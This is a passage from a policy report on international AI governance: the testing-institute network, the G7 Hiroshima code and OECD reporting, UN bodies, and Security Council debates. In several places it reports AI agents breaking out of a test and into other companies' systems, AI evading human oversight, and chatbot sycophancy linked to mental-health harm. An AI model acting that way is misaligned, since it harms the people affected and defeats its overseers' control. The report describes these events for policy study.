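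Two institutes could follow all of this guidance and still report different scores, because it does not specify how much effort to put into elicitation. It also leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough and which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize. Nobody yet knows how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model does not mention it.

The list of subjects that the guidance leaves out is more telling. It does not cover:

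- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of agents, except where the general advice happens to apply;
- tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than with, say, an internet search;
- the interpretation of results.

Ministers at Seoul named two severe risks, AI that helps people with weapons and AI that evades human oversight. Uplift studies bear most directly on the first, and agent and propensity tests on the second. The Network's only joint guidance so far omits all of these tests, which governments would most need to act on their declaration. The omission may be temporary. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members began with automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run those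 first, and they intend to give agents particular attention next.

Individual members have meanwhile published answers to some of the February questions. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test questions about weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. France's institute advises evaluators to work out first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. That is sound advice, but it is hard to say which decision the Network's own tests will inform.

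### The disappearance of "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. Its two best-known members had already changed their names that year: the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June.

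The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the Network's new name to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called trust the foundation of progress. One can read the change as a retreat. The trade publication MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), and the Network's documents now include a good deal about helping businesses adopt AI with confidence.

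On another reading, members narrowed the Network's purpose to something the United States could still support. The Trump administration was hostile to international oversight of AI, but it had kept its own testing institute and wanted good measurements. The British announcement does not mention this motive, so this is an inference from the timing.

The record since then fits the second reading somewhat better. A retreat from safety would probably have changed the content of the members' work, which has changed little. The Network was already concentrating on methods in 2024, when it tested a model on school mathematics and said it was not looking for new safety findings. After the change of name, Singapore and South Korea followed up the agent exercise with a joint test of whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use, which Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published in June.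 This test is safety research, although only two members took part.

American involvement also seems to have recovered. The United States was absent from the 2025 agent exercise, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written. In 2026 NIST published its own notice of the members' agreed principles, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the July guidance draws more on a NIST document than on any other source. This doesn't prove that the new name made the difference, since the Americans might have stayed anyway.

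The most sensitive American work has clearly moved. CAISI has signed up more companies since it was renamed, and the June order gave the NSA a leading part in testing for hacking ability. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers but does not provide for sharing them with other governments. The network's other members can therefore help improve the methods without learning what the Americans find when they test an unreleased model.

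### Where technical cooperation stops

Even if the institutes solved their remaining technical problems and always got the same score for the same model, governments would still have to decide what score is too dangerous. Seah and colleagues report that an agent handled fewer than half of its tasks safely, but members have not agreed on a minimum pass rate that such an agent should meet before anyone sells it. The NSA's threshold is a US threshold, and crossing it only makes a model's developer eligible for a voluntary scheme.

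Better methods do not guarantee access to models either. Three of the Network's tests used open-weight models, and no report of a joint exercise describes testing a model before its release. Members that want to test unreleased models depend on what each company will allow, and a company that expects a bad result has a reason to offer less access or less time. Members' agreements with companies can also change with politics, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did after the change of administration in Washington.

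Finally, no one in the Network has to act on a bad result. Members warned in 2025 that their findings did not show whether any model was safe to release. In the agent exercise they did not name the models, so a business could not use the results to avoid the worse one. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed strengthening the June order so that the public would not have to take AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". If an institute found that a model had crossed one of its developer's own thresholds, neither the Network nor the order would require the company to act on its Seoul promises.

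## The G7 code of conduct and its reporting system

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The group has written a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and asks them to report publicly on how they follow it, but it doesn't test models. This effort, called the Hiroshima Process, mostly sets standards, the second of the six jobs.

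### From Hiroshima to a questionnaire

G7 leaders began the process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October they announced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct, according to National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). The Bletchley summit opened two days later. The principles apply to anyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and the code gives developers more detailed guidance based on them.

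The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on companies to follow it while governments work out more lasting rules, and it leaves each country free to apply it differently. The G7 governments also promised to propose ways of monitoring what companies do. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to design a monitoring system, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations in ten countries that summer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*, and opened the finished system in February 2025.

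Governments outside the G7 can support the process through a Friends Group. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, put its membership at 57 countries and one region. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

### The eleven actions

The code asks developers to:

1. find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release;
2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them;
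3. publish what their systems can do, where they fall short and what people should not use them for;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
5. adopt risk-management policies and disclose them;
6. invest in security, including the protection of model weights from thieves and disloyal staff;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks;
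8. give priority to research on reducing risks;
9. give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to write technical standards and use them;
11. control the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code is fairly specific about severe dangers. The first action commits developers to consider, "as appropriate", whether a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, whether it could help in cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself or train other models. They should also consider whether a single event could start a chain reaction that affects an entire city. Ministers in Seoul described some of the same dangers seven months later.

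The code is much vaguer about how much developers have to do to follow it. It says they should not build or release systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but sets no threshold for a substantial risk. A company can say it follows the code whether it tests a model for an afternoon or for months.

### How one action becomes a published answer

Under the G7 code, developers should combine their own tests with independent ones, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should test in secure environments at several stages, especially before release, and keep records.

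The OECD turned the code into the 39 questions of its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Question 1c asks how a company tests a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". It does not mention the dangers listed in the code, and it does not ask what the tests found or what result would stop a release. A later question asks which test results the company publishes elsewhere.

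Three leading developers answered in April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes red-teaming by people and by software. Before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to successive versions for several months. The company also says it has worked with the American and British government institutes and with independent groups such as METR and Apollo, and it links to some of those groups' findings on another model, o1.

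Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names four risks that the company tests its frontier models for: self-proliferation, offensive hacking, harm to children and persuasion. It describes several kinds of red team but gives no results. Anthropic's answer to the same question, in its own *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is a single sentence that directs the reader to a section of the company's website. Most of its other answers take the same form.

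Readers can check part of OpenAI's answer by opening the document on o1, and METR or Apollo could object publicly if OpenAI misdescribed their work. For the GPT-4o figures, readers have to take OpenAI's word. In its answer, OpenAI doesn't say how long outsiders had with the final version, whether their tests were hard enough to expose a dangerous ability, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. Both examples concern models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about later ones. Anthropic's answer relies on a web page that the company can rewrite at any time.

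The OECD does not review or verify submissions before publishing them, and publication does not certify compliance with the code, according to the disclaimer on its list of reports.

### Who has reported

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 of them in 2025 and the other 35 since 2 October 2026.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 (to 19 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes |
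| OpenAI | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | apparently |
| Amazon | yes | no |
| Cohere | no | yes |
| Mistral AI | no | no |
| Meta | no | no |
| xAI | no | no |
| Any Chinese developer | no | no |
| All organisations | 25 | 35 |

The growth came almost entirely from outside frontier AI. More than half of the organisations that reported in 2026 were new, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Ten of the new organisations were based in France, where none had reported the year before. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so its government's recruiting probably explains much of this. A preparatory school in South Korea has reported in both years.

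Pledges have not reliably predicted which organisations report. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had pledged by late May 2026 to use the new version of the questionnaire. Fewer than half had published a report by 19 November, and Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not. Anthropic was not on the OECD (2026) list of pledges but published a report.

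Meta and xAI could report if they wished, but Chinese developers apparently could not. The rules that Bogen and colleagues described in January 2026 required an organisation to come from a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or from a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions. The rules also excluded companies from up to 13 countries whose governments had joined the Friends Group, including the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based.

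### What the reports are worth

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) examined the answers of the first 20 organisations to respond. It concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more secure, and that many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated tests. Since nobody had verified the answers, they are better evidence of what companies regard as good practice than of what they do.

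Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI or AI policy, and interviewed people who had designed or used the system. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. They are hard to compare because thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in force from those they were planning or trying out. They often mentioned safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well a safeguard worked.

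Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, and referred readers to documents they had already published. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Those ties would encourage the researchers to go easy on large developers, so they are unlikely to explain this criticism.

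Stricter questions would make the reports easier to compare, but companies might then stay away. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and heard objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports. A company that expects a low rank can stop reporting. Participation was already patchy. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the reporting system had submitted a report.

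### The May 2026 update

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Companies now tick boxes for many answers and add explanations. The main aim was to attract smaller firms, which the OECD (2026) expected to benefit most from the simpler format. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations that struggled with some questions, so that the main form could stay demanding. The OECD kept a single form and marked which questions suit companies that build models, those that build applications and those that only use them.

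The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, is in some ways stricter for frontier developers. Its question on testing has a box for independent red-teaming and asks whether any national AI safety or security institute takes part. A follow-up asks who has the authority to release a model, what evidence and approvals they need, and which safeguards must be in place first. The form also has new questions about controlling agents.

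The OECD also asks how a company defines the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, and refers to the Seoul commitments. Later summits had dropped the subject. The question demands little, since a company without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead. In its questions about testing, the OECD does not ask how any particular model scored.

The questions about incidents have improved too. The first version had only a yes-or-no question about whether a company used incident reports to identify risks, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered yes. The new version includes a question about how such reports lead to corrective action.

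The OECD has also worked on common definitions, since sharing reports is of little use if each organisation counts different things. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous dose is an incident if a patient takes it, but a hazard if a nurse notices the mistake in time. Speakers at a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues discussed how to get more organisations to adopt the OECD's taxonomy of incidents. The taxonomy doesn't require anyone to report incidents, but any scheme for shared incident reporting would need a similar one.

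### Kananaskis and Évian

G7 leaders have turned to other aspects of AI. In June 2025, at Kananaskis, Canada, they issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", mostly about helping governments and small businesses adopt the technology and about its demand for energy.

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, the French hosts brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The leaders adopted nine declarations. Their clearest commitments on AI were to age-appropriate systems for children and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also discussed sharing information about incidents and securing supply chains.

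The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, although the OECD had launched the new questionnaire less than three weeks before the summit opened. The reporting system continued, since officials and the OECD run it between summits. But the leaders missed an opportunity to press Meta, which had never submitted a report. A public request from them is one of the few forms of pressure available in a voluntary scheme.

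### The case for the code and its limits

Supporters can point to a shared vocabulary. Seven governments with different legal traditions agreed on what a responsible developer should do. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, regard this as a promising sign of international alignment. Most of the leading American developers have also submitted reports, although the US government refused to sign the Paris statement. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can help companies by exposing gaps and clarifying who is responsible for what. Business customers can use the reports to question a supplier.

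The code's use as a base for national rules is harder to show. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which suggests that binding law shapes the reports at least as much as the code shapes law. The code could still help a government that has no AI law and wants a text other countries already accept.

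The lack of any audit would be fairly easy to remedy in part. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did the checking and what they found. Penalties would be harder to introduce, because a company could avoid a fine for a bad report by not reporting, unless a government made reporting compulsory. Even then, a G7 government could compel only companies within its jurisdiction. China had no part in writing the code, and Chinese developers have made no promises under it.

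## The United Nations: a scientific panel, a dialogue and the Security Council

Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, including China and many small states that are not part of the G7 or the network of testing institutes. In 2025 the UN's members created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a dialogue in which all 193 of them can discuss AI. Neither can compel a government or a company to do anything. The Security Council can, but so far its members have only talked about frontier AI.

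### How the two new bodies came about

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement rather than a treaty, at the Summit of the Future. Its commitments included a scientific panel (Onmanorama, 2026) and a global dialogue on governing AI. After further negotiations, the General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

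Climate policy has a similar division of labour. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews the science, and governments negotiate at yearly conferences. Climate negotiators, however, have a treaty to work from. In the AI Dialogue governments exchange good practices, share experiences and try to build common approaches, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). (ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for digital technology and helps to run the Dialogue.)

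### The Panel and its first report

The UN chose the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review. The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

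The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. It covers seven subjects, including the economy, human rights and the wellbeing of children, a much wider scope than that of the International AI Safety Report. Tanner and colleagues report that, by the Panel's estimate, the capacity of AI agents to handle software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, the capacity grows threefold to eightfold in a year, so an annual report on agents is badly out of date before the next one appears.

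The Panel therefore also publishes shorter briefs. One, issued in September 2026, covered agents that act against their developers' intentions and described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test two months earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Another, on capacity-building, followed on 22 November.

In its July report, the Panel also documented links between severe mental health problems and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. It concluded that lack of access to AI only partly explains why some countries fall behind. A country may have cheap access to a foreign chatbot and still lack the engineers, computing power and trained officials needed to influence how the technology develops.

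Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the Panel's work on the evidence. They describe the report as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, from the UN Innovation Network, describes the Panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. Leaving out recommendations makes it harder for a government to dismiss a finding because it dislikes the policy attached to it. But officials must then work out for themselves what the findings imply, which is hardest for the countries with the least expertise.

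Evidence and policy are not always easy to separate. The Panel favoured a mixture of binding and voluntary measures, which is at least a general policy view. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI when he addressed the Council in September. Panel members are free to hold such views, but a government that opposes licensing now has a reason to treat the Panel's findings as advocacy.

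Some researchers doubt the Panel's independence. On 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published a Tech Policy Press article whose title states that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence" (listed by Tanner and colleagues). Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but a scientist who takes no instructions from an AI company may still depend on one for research money or access to models.

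Experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw international forums converging on the same list of risks, partly because of the Panel's report and the other main scientific review, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the Panel and leads the other review, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

### Two days in Geneva

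The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between countries, safety and trust, and human rights and oversight.

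The United States kept a low profile. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative stressed the need for credible, independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

The meeting ended with a summary written by the co-chairs, not a negotiated text. It covers the discussion and the points on which views seemed to be converging. No government could hold out for softer wording, but because none has agreed to the summary, nobody can later accuse a state of breaking a commitment.

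The most concrete idea to come out of Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI initiatives without setting up a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains how it might start. Costa Rica suggested that interested countries reach a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning that their separate rules would at least fit together. The British think tank thinks they could do this through:

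- shared terms;
- comparable categories of risk;
- consistent documentation;
- compatible incident reports;
- tests that work in several languages.

A developer in a small country could then test its product once and use the results in several markets. Chatham House considers these measures technical enough for governments to agree on them despite geopolitical tension. That may be optimistic about risk categories, which look harder to agree on than shared terms and documents. A government that places a system in the highest category will be under pressure to restrict it.

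### Capacity or safety first

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society. In the written submissions, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions are not a representative survey, because people chose whether to write. According to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), more than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil-society groups sent more than any other type of participant.

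That regional balance is some evidence against the idea that only rich countries care about AI safety, but it isn't conclusive because ITU gives the rankings by type of participant, not by region. Governments may have ranked capacity first because a ministry with no AI specialists can do little with a safety standard, and it can ask the UN for money and training more easily than it can ask a Californian company to delay a model.

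The conflict is smaller than it appears, because a country needs skilled people and computers to test whether a model is safe. In its November brief, the Panel argued that countries should test AI systems in their own languages to find where the systems fail or are unsafe. It found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica (2026). English had no consistent advantage in the testing institutes' earlier agent exercise, but most of the nine languages tested have far more speakers and written text than a Caribbean creole.

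Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, raised a safety problem specific to countries that buy AI from abroad. At the UN special summit in her country in November, an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said it should, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. Her government would need technical staff who could judge when to use such a switch, and enough bargaining power to get it into the contract.

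Open-weight models create a real conflict between building capacity and preventing misuse. Countries without a frontier developer can adapt and run these models themselves, but so can anyone who wants to misuse them. Governments that put capacity first will tend to welcome the release of a powerful open model, while those most worried about biological weapons may want to prevent it. The co-chairs could leave this disagreement unresolved in their summary because nobody had to sign it.

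Aneja and Gupta object to the emphasis on capacity for a different reason. They argue that the UN treats more access to AI as good in itself, and so avoids asking who profits from its spread and whether it helps poor countries develop. They also say that the Dialogue and the Panel said too little about which companies and governments cause the harms they discussed, and that the Dialogue largely omitted the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance.

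According to CADE, the summary's recurring themes were closer to the governments' ranking than to the other groups'. These themes included the gap between countries, investment in capacity and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. Safety had its own session in Geneva, but CADE doesn't list the control of frontier models among the themes.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

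The Security Council deals with threats to international peace, so its members first had to decide whether AI fell within that remit. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Members also held informal sessions, including one on disinformation and hate speech.

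President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired a larger debate on 24 September 2025. Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spoke first. Guterres warned of cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of technological power. He also wanted a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said the world was about to be "flooded with super-powerful AI" and that the only way forward was resilience, according to the United Nations record.

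France called the next meeting, on 23 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. The French argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI spreads knowledge that people can use for harm as well as good, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident (Puel, 2026, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*).

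Bengio briefed the Council with three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Their main requests appear below. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports most of them, and Stanciuc reports the request for licences.

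| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them; licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast and accurate incident reports; secure channels for warnings about new weaknesses and threats |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to evaluate models and verify promises; common tests for misuse and loss of control; notice of incidents that matter for global security |
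| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of the full record of what an agent did; wider use of open-source AI |

All four wanted countries to learn more about incidents. Amodei went furthest towards a checkable agreement, since he asked for both commitments and a way to verify them. None of the requests in the table would require the Council to impose sanctions, and governments could pursue most of them in other forums.

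The speakers disagreed about responsibility and control. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, adding that companies which claimed they would slow down if they could were able to do so. Delangue thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would hold powerful AI while everyone else went without, and he warned against letting frightening stories drive decisions.

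Bengio acknowledged that some people suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. Companies might also support common standards because these would bind their competitors, but a standard can be useful whatever its supporters' motives.

### The members' answers

In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Shang and Tan (2026) reported the members' replies for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Barrot wanted countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global system of governance. He thought developers should not increase AI's abilities faster than people learn to understand and control them. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments had to ensure AI was safe and companies were open about it, and should get better at preventing accidents.

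The other three permanent members were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause and dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's ambassador called for international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. He wanted any international discussion to be between governments and proceed by consensus.

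No resolution followed, probably because of the members' positions. A text requiring countries to submit their frontier models to international tests would have conflicted with what both Kratsios and the Russian diplomat had just said, and either the United States or Russia could have vetoed it. France might have found enough support for a milder text, such as one encouraging governments to share incident reports voluntarily. But the General Assembly can recommend that too, without the risk of a veto.

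A month after the meeting, Barrot called it the first stage of an international effort that would take time but was irreversible. The Council has engaged more with AI since 2023. But the United States convened the 2024 meeting before its change of administration and by 2026 was warning against where such meetings might lead, so it is hard to accept that the effort is irreversible.

### A framework within a year

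Guterres made his most ambitious proposal on 23 November 2026, five weeks before he was due to leave office. At the close of the special summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported his request and included the judgement that international regulation looked like "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

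The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also include help for countries that cannot carry these out alone. Guterres also wanted governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he took the proposal to the Security Council, where he asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

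His list touches on most of what an international arrangement could do, but he did not say who would carry out the independent oversight or what would happen to a country that refused it. The collective call from Barbados was more cautious than his own deadline, because it was only for member states to begin discussions on a framework. Governments could do that within a year without agreeing on anything.

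The summit's other proposals were mostly about capacity. The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the global South. It also proposed regional pools of AI chips, so that every country could get a basic amount of computing power. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

His earlier deadline for autonomous weapons is not encouraging. In September 2025 he called for a binding treaty by 2026, and in November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating one. Military AI is in some ways a harder subject, because armies want the weapons, but there was a clear proposal for a ban, while the AI framework has no draft text.

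Guterres's successor should take office on 1 January 2027. The Security Council must first recommend a candidate for the General Assembly to appoint. On 4 December the Council still could not agree on which of the eight candidates to recommend, according to AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was running in September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* Several proposals for an international AI body are modelled on the IAEA, but that alone doesn't indicate what Grossi would do about AI.

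A new secretary-general cannot abolish the Dialogue or the Panel, because the General Assembly created both in the same resolution. Chatham House warns that the Dialogue could still become a lower priority, and the same is true of the Panel. Guterres's framework is more vulnerable because no resolution supports it yet. It needs either a successor who takes it up or a group of governments willing to draft a resolution. Guterres said he would advise his successor that humanity needs proper control of AI to keep control of its world.

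### What universal membership is worth

Those who think universal membership is an achievement can point to the number of governments previously absent from discussions of AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva, which would be about two-thirds of the delegations, had never taken part in any such discussion. Taken literally, this is probably too strong, since every UN member could take part in the General Assembly's debates on AI, but it is close to the Panel's count of 118 countries outside the main discussions of AI governance.

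Interest in AI at the United Nations has also grown. The Center on International Cooperation reports that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements during the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Several experts at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised considered Geneva the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance.

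Aneja and Gupta welcome the wider participation but doubt that it will change much by itself. They argue that the UN can bring people together and give weight to their concerns, but has no legal authority to turn a dialogue into enforceable commitments. They also point out that researchers and campaigners had documented many of the harms long before the Geneva meeting, so another discussion adds little. Chatham House accepts that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful to other countries that want compatible rules.

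Wide membership is valuable for scientific assessment, because a finding carries more weight when governments around the world helped set up the body that produced it. It also helps with incident reports and language testing, where a country with no AI industry can contribute information that nobody else has. It matters much less for limits on frontier training, because agreement from countries such as Kenya and Uruguay would not restrict the largest data centres in the United States and China.

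Including every country also raises the risk of gridlock. Chatham House hopes that smaller coalitions can avoid this by working within the Dialogue, which implies that all 193 states are unlikely to move together. One speaker at the July meeting said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies without creating new rules, as a conductor coordinates an orchestra, though those bodies may not follow the UN as readily as an orchestra follows its conductor. Participants at the same meeting agreed that American involvement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum.

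### What could change in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, at the same time as a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. It may be the last, because governments have so far authorised no sessions after it. Tanner and colleagues note that the Panel, by contrast, has a three-year term. Unless governments authorise more sessions, the Panel will continue to produce evidence after the Dialogue, its main audience, has stopped meeting.

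A simple renewal looks achievable. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue after Geneva. The General Assembly can extend it by majority vote, so the United States could not block an extension alone. Renewal would preserve the only AI forum that all member states can attend by right.

Governments could also ask more of the Dialogue. Aneja and Gupta want it to separate problems that still need discussion from harms that are already well documented. For the documented harms, they propose mandatory disclosure by companies and enforceable red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross. They also propose regular regional meetings with the money and authority to influence the agenda. These meetings would be much easier to arrange than the red lines, which would require governments to pass laws or agree on a treaty.

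The Dialogue could also negotiate its conclusions instead of leaving them to the co-chairs. States would then have agreed to the text, and the Panel's next annual report, due in time for the session, could supply the evidence for it. But any government could demand changes before joining a consensus, and the United States has already said it opposes global governance of AI, so the result might be as bland as the New Delhi declaration.

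The New York session falls six months before Guterres's one-year deadline, so it is the obvious place to begin work on his framework. Governments could start with the incident definitions and reporting that Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for, since these would not require anyone to stop a training run. But experts at the July meeting doubted that the UN would produce much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

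## The United States and China: rival groupings and direct talks

The United States and China build most frontier AI, and they disagree about who should govern it. Each leads its own group of states and restricts what the other can buy. They have also begun to talk directly, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

### What each government wants

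The Trump administration objects on principle to international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, and he gave much the same warning a year later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration argued that many international efforts promote burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have used some of them to shape technical standards. It proposed instead to sell American chips, models and software to friendly countries so that they do not depend on a rival's.

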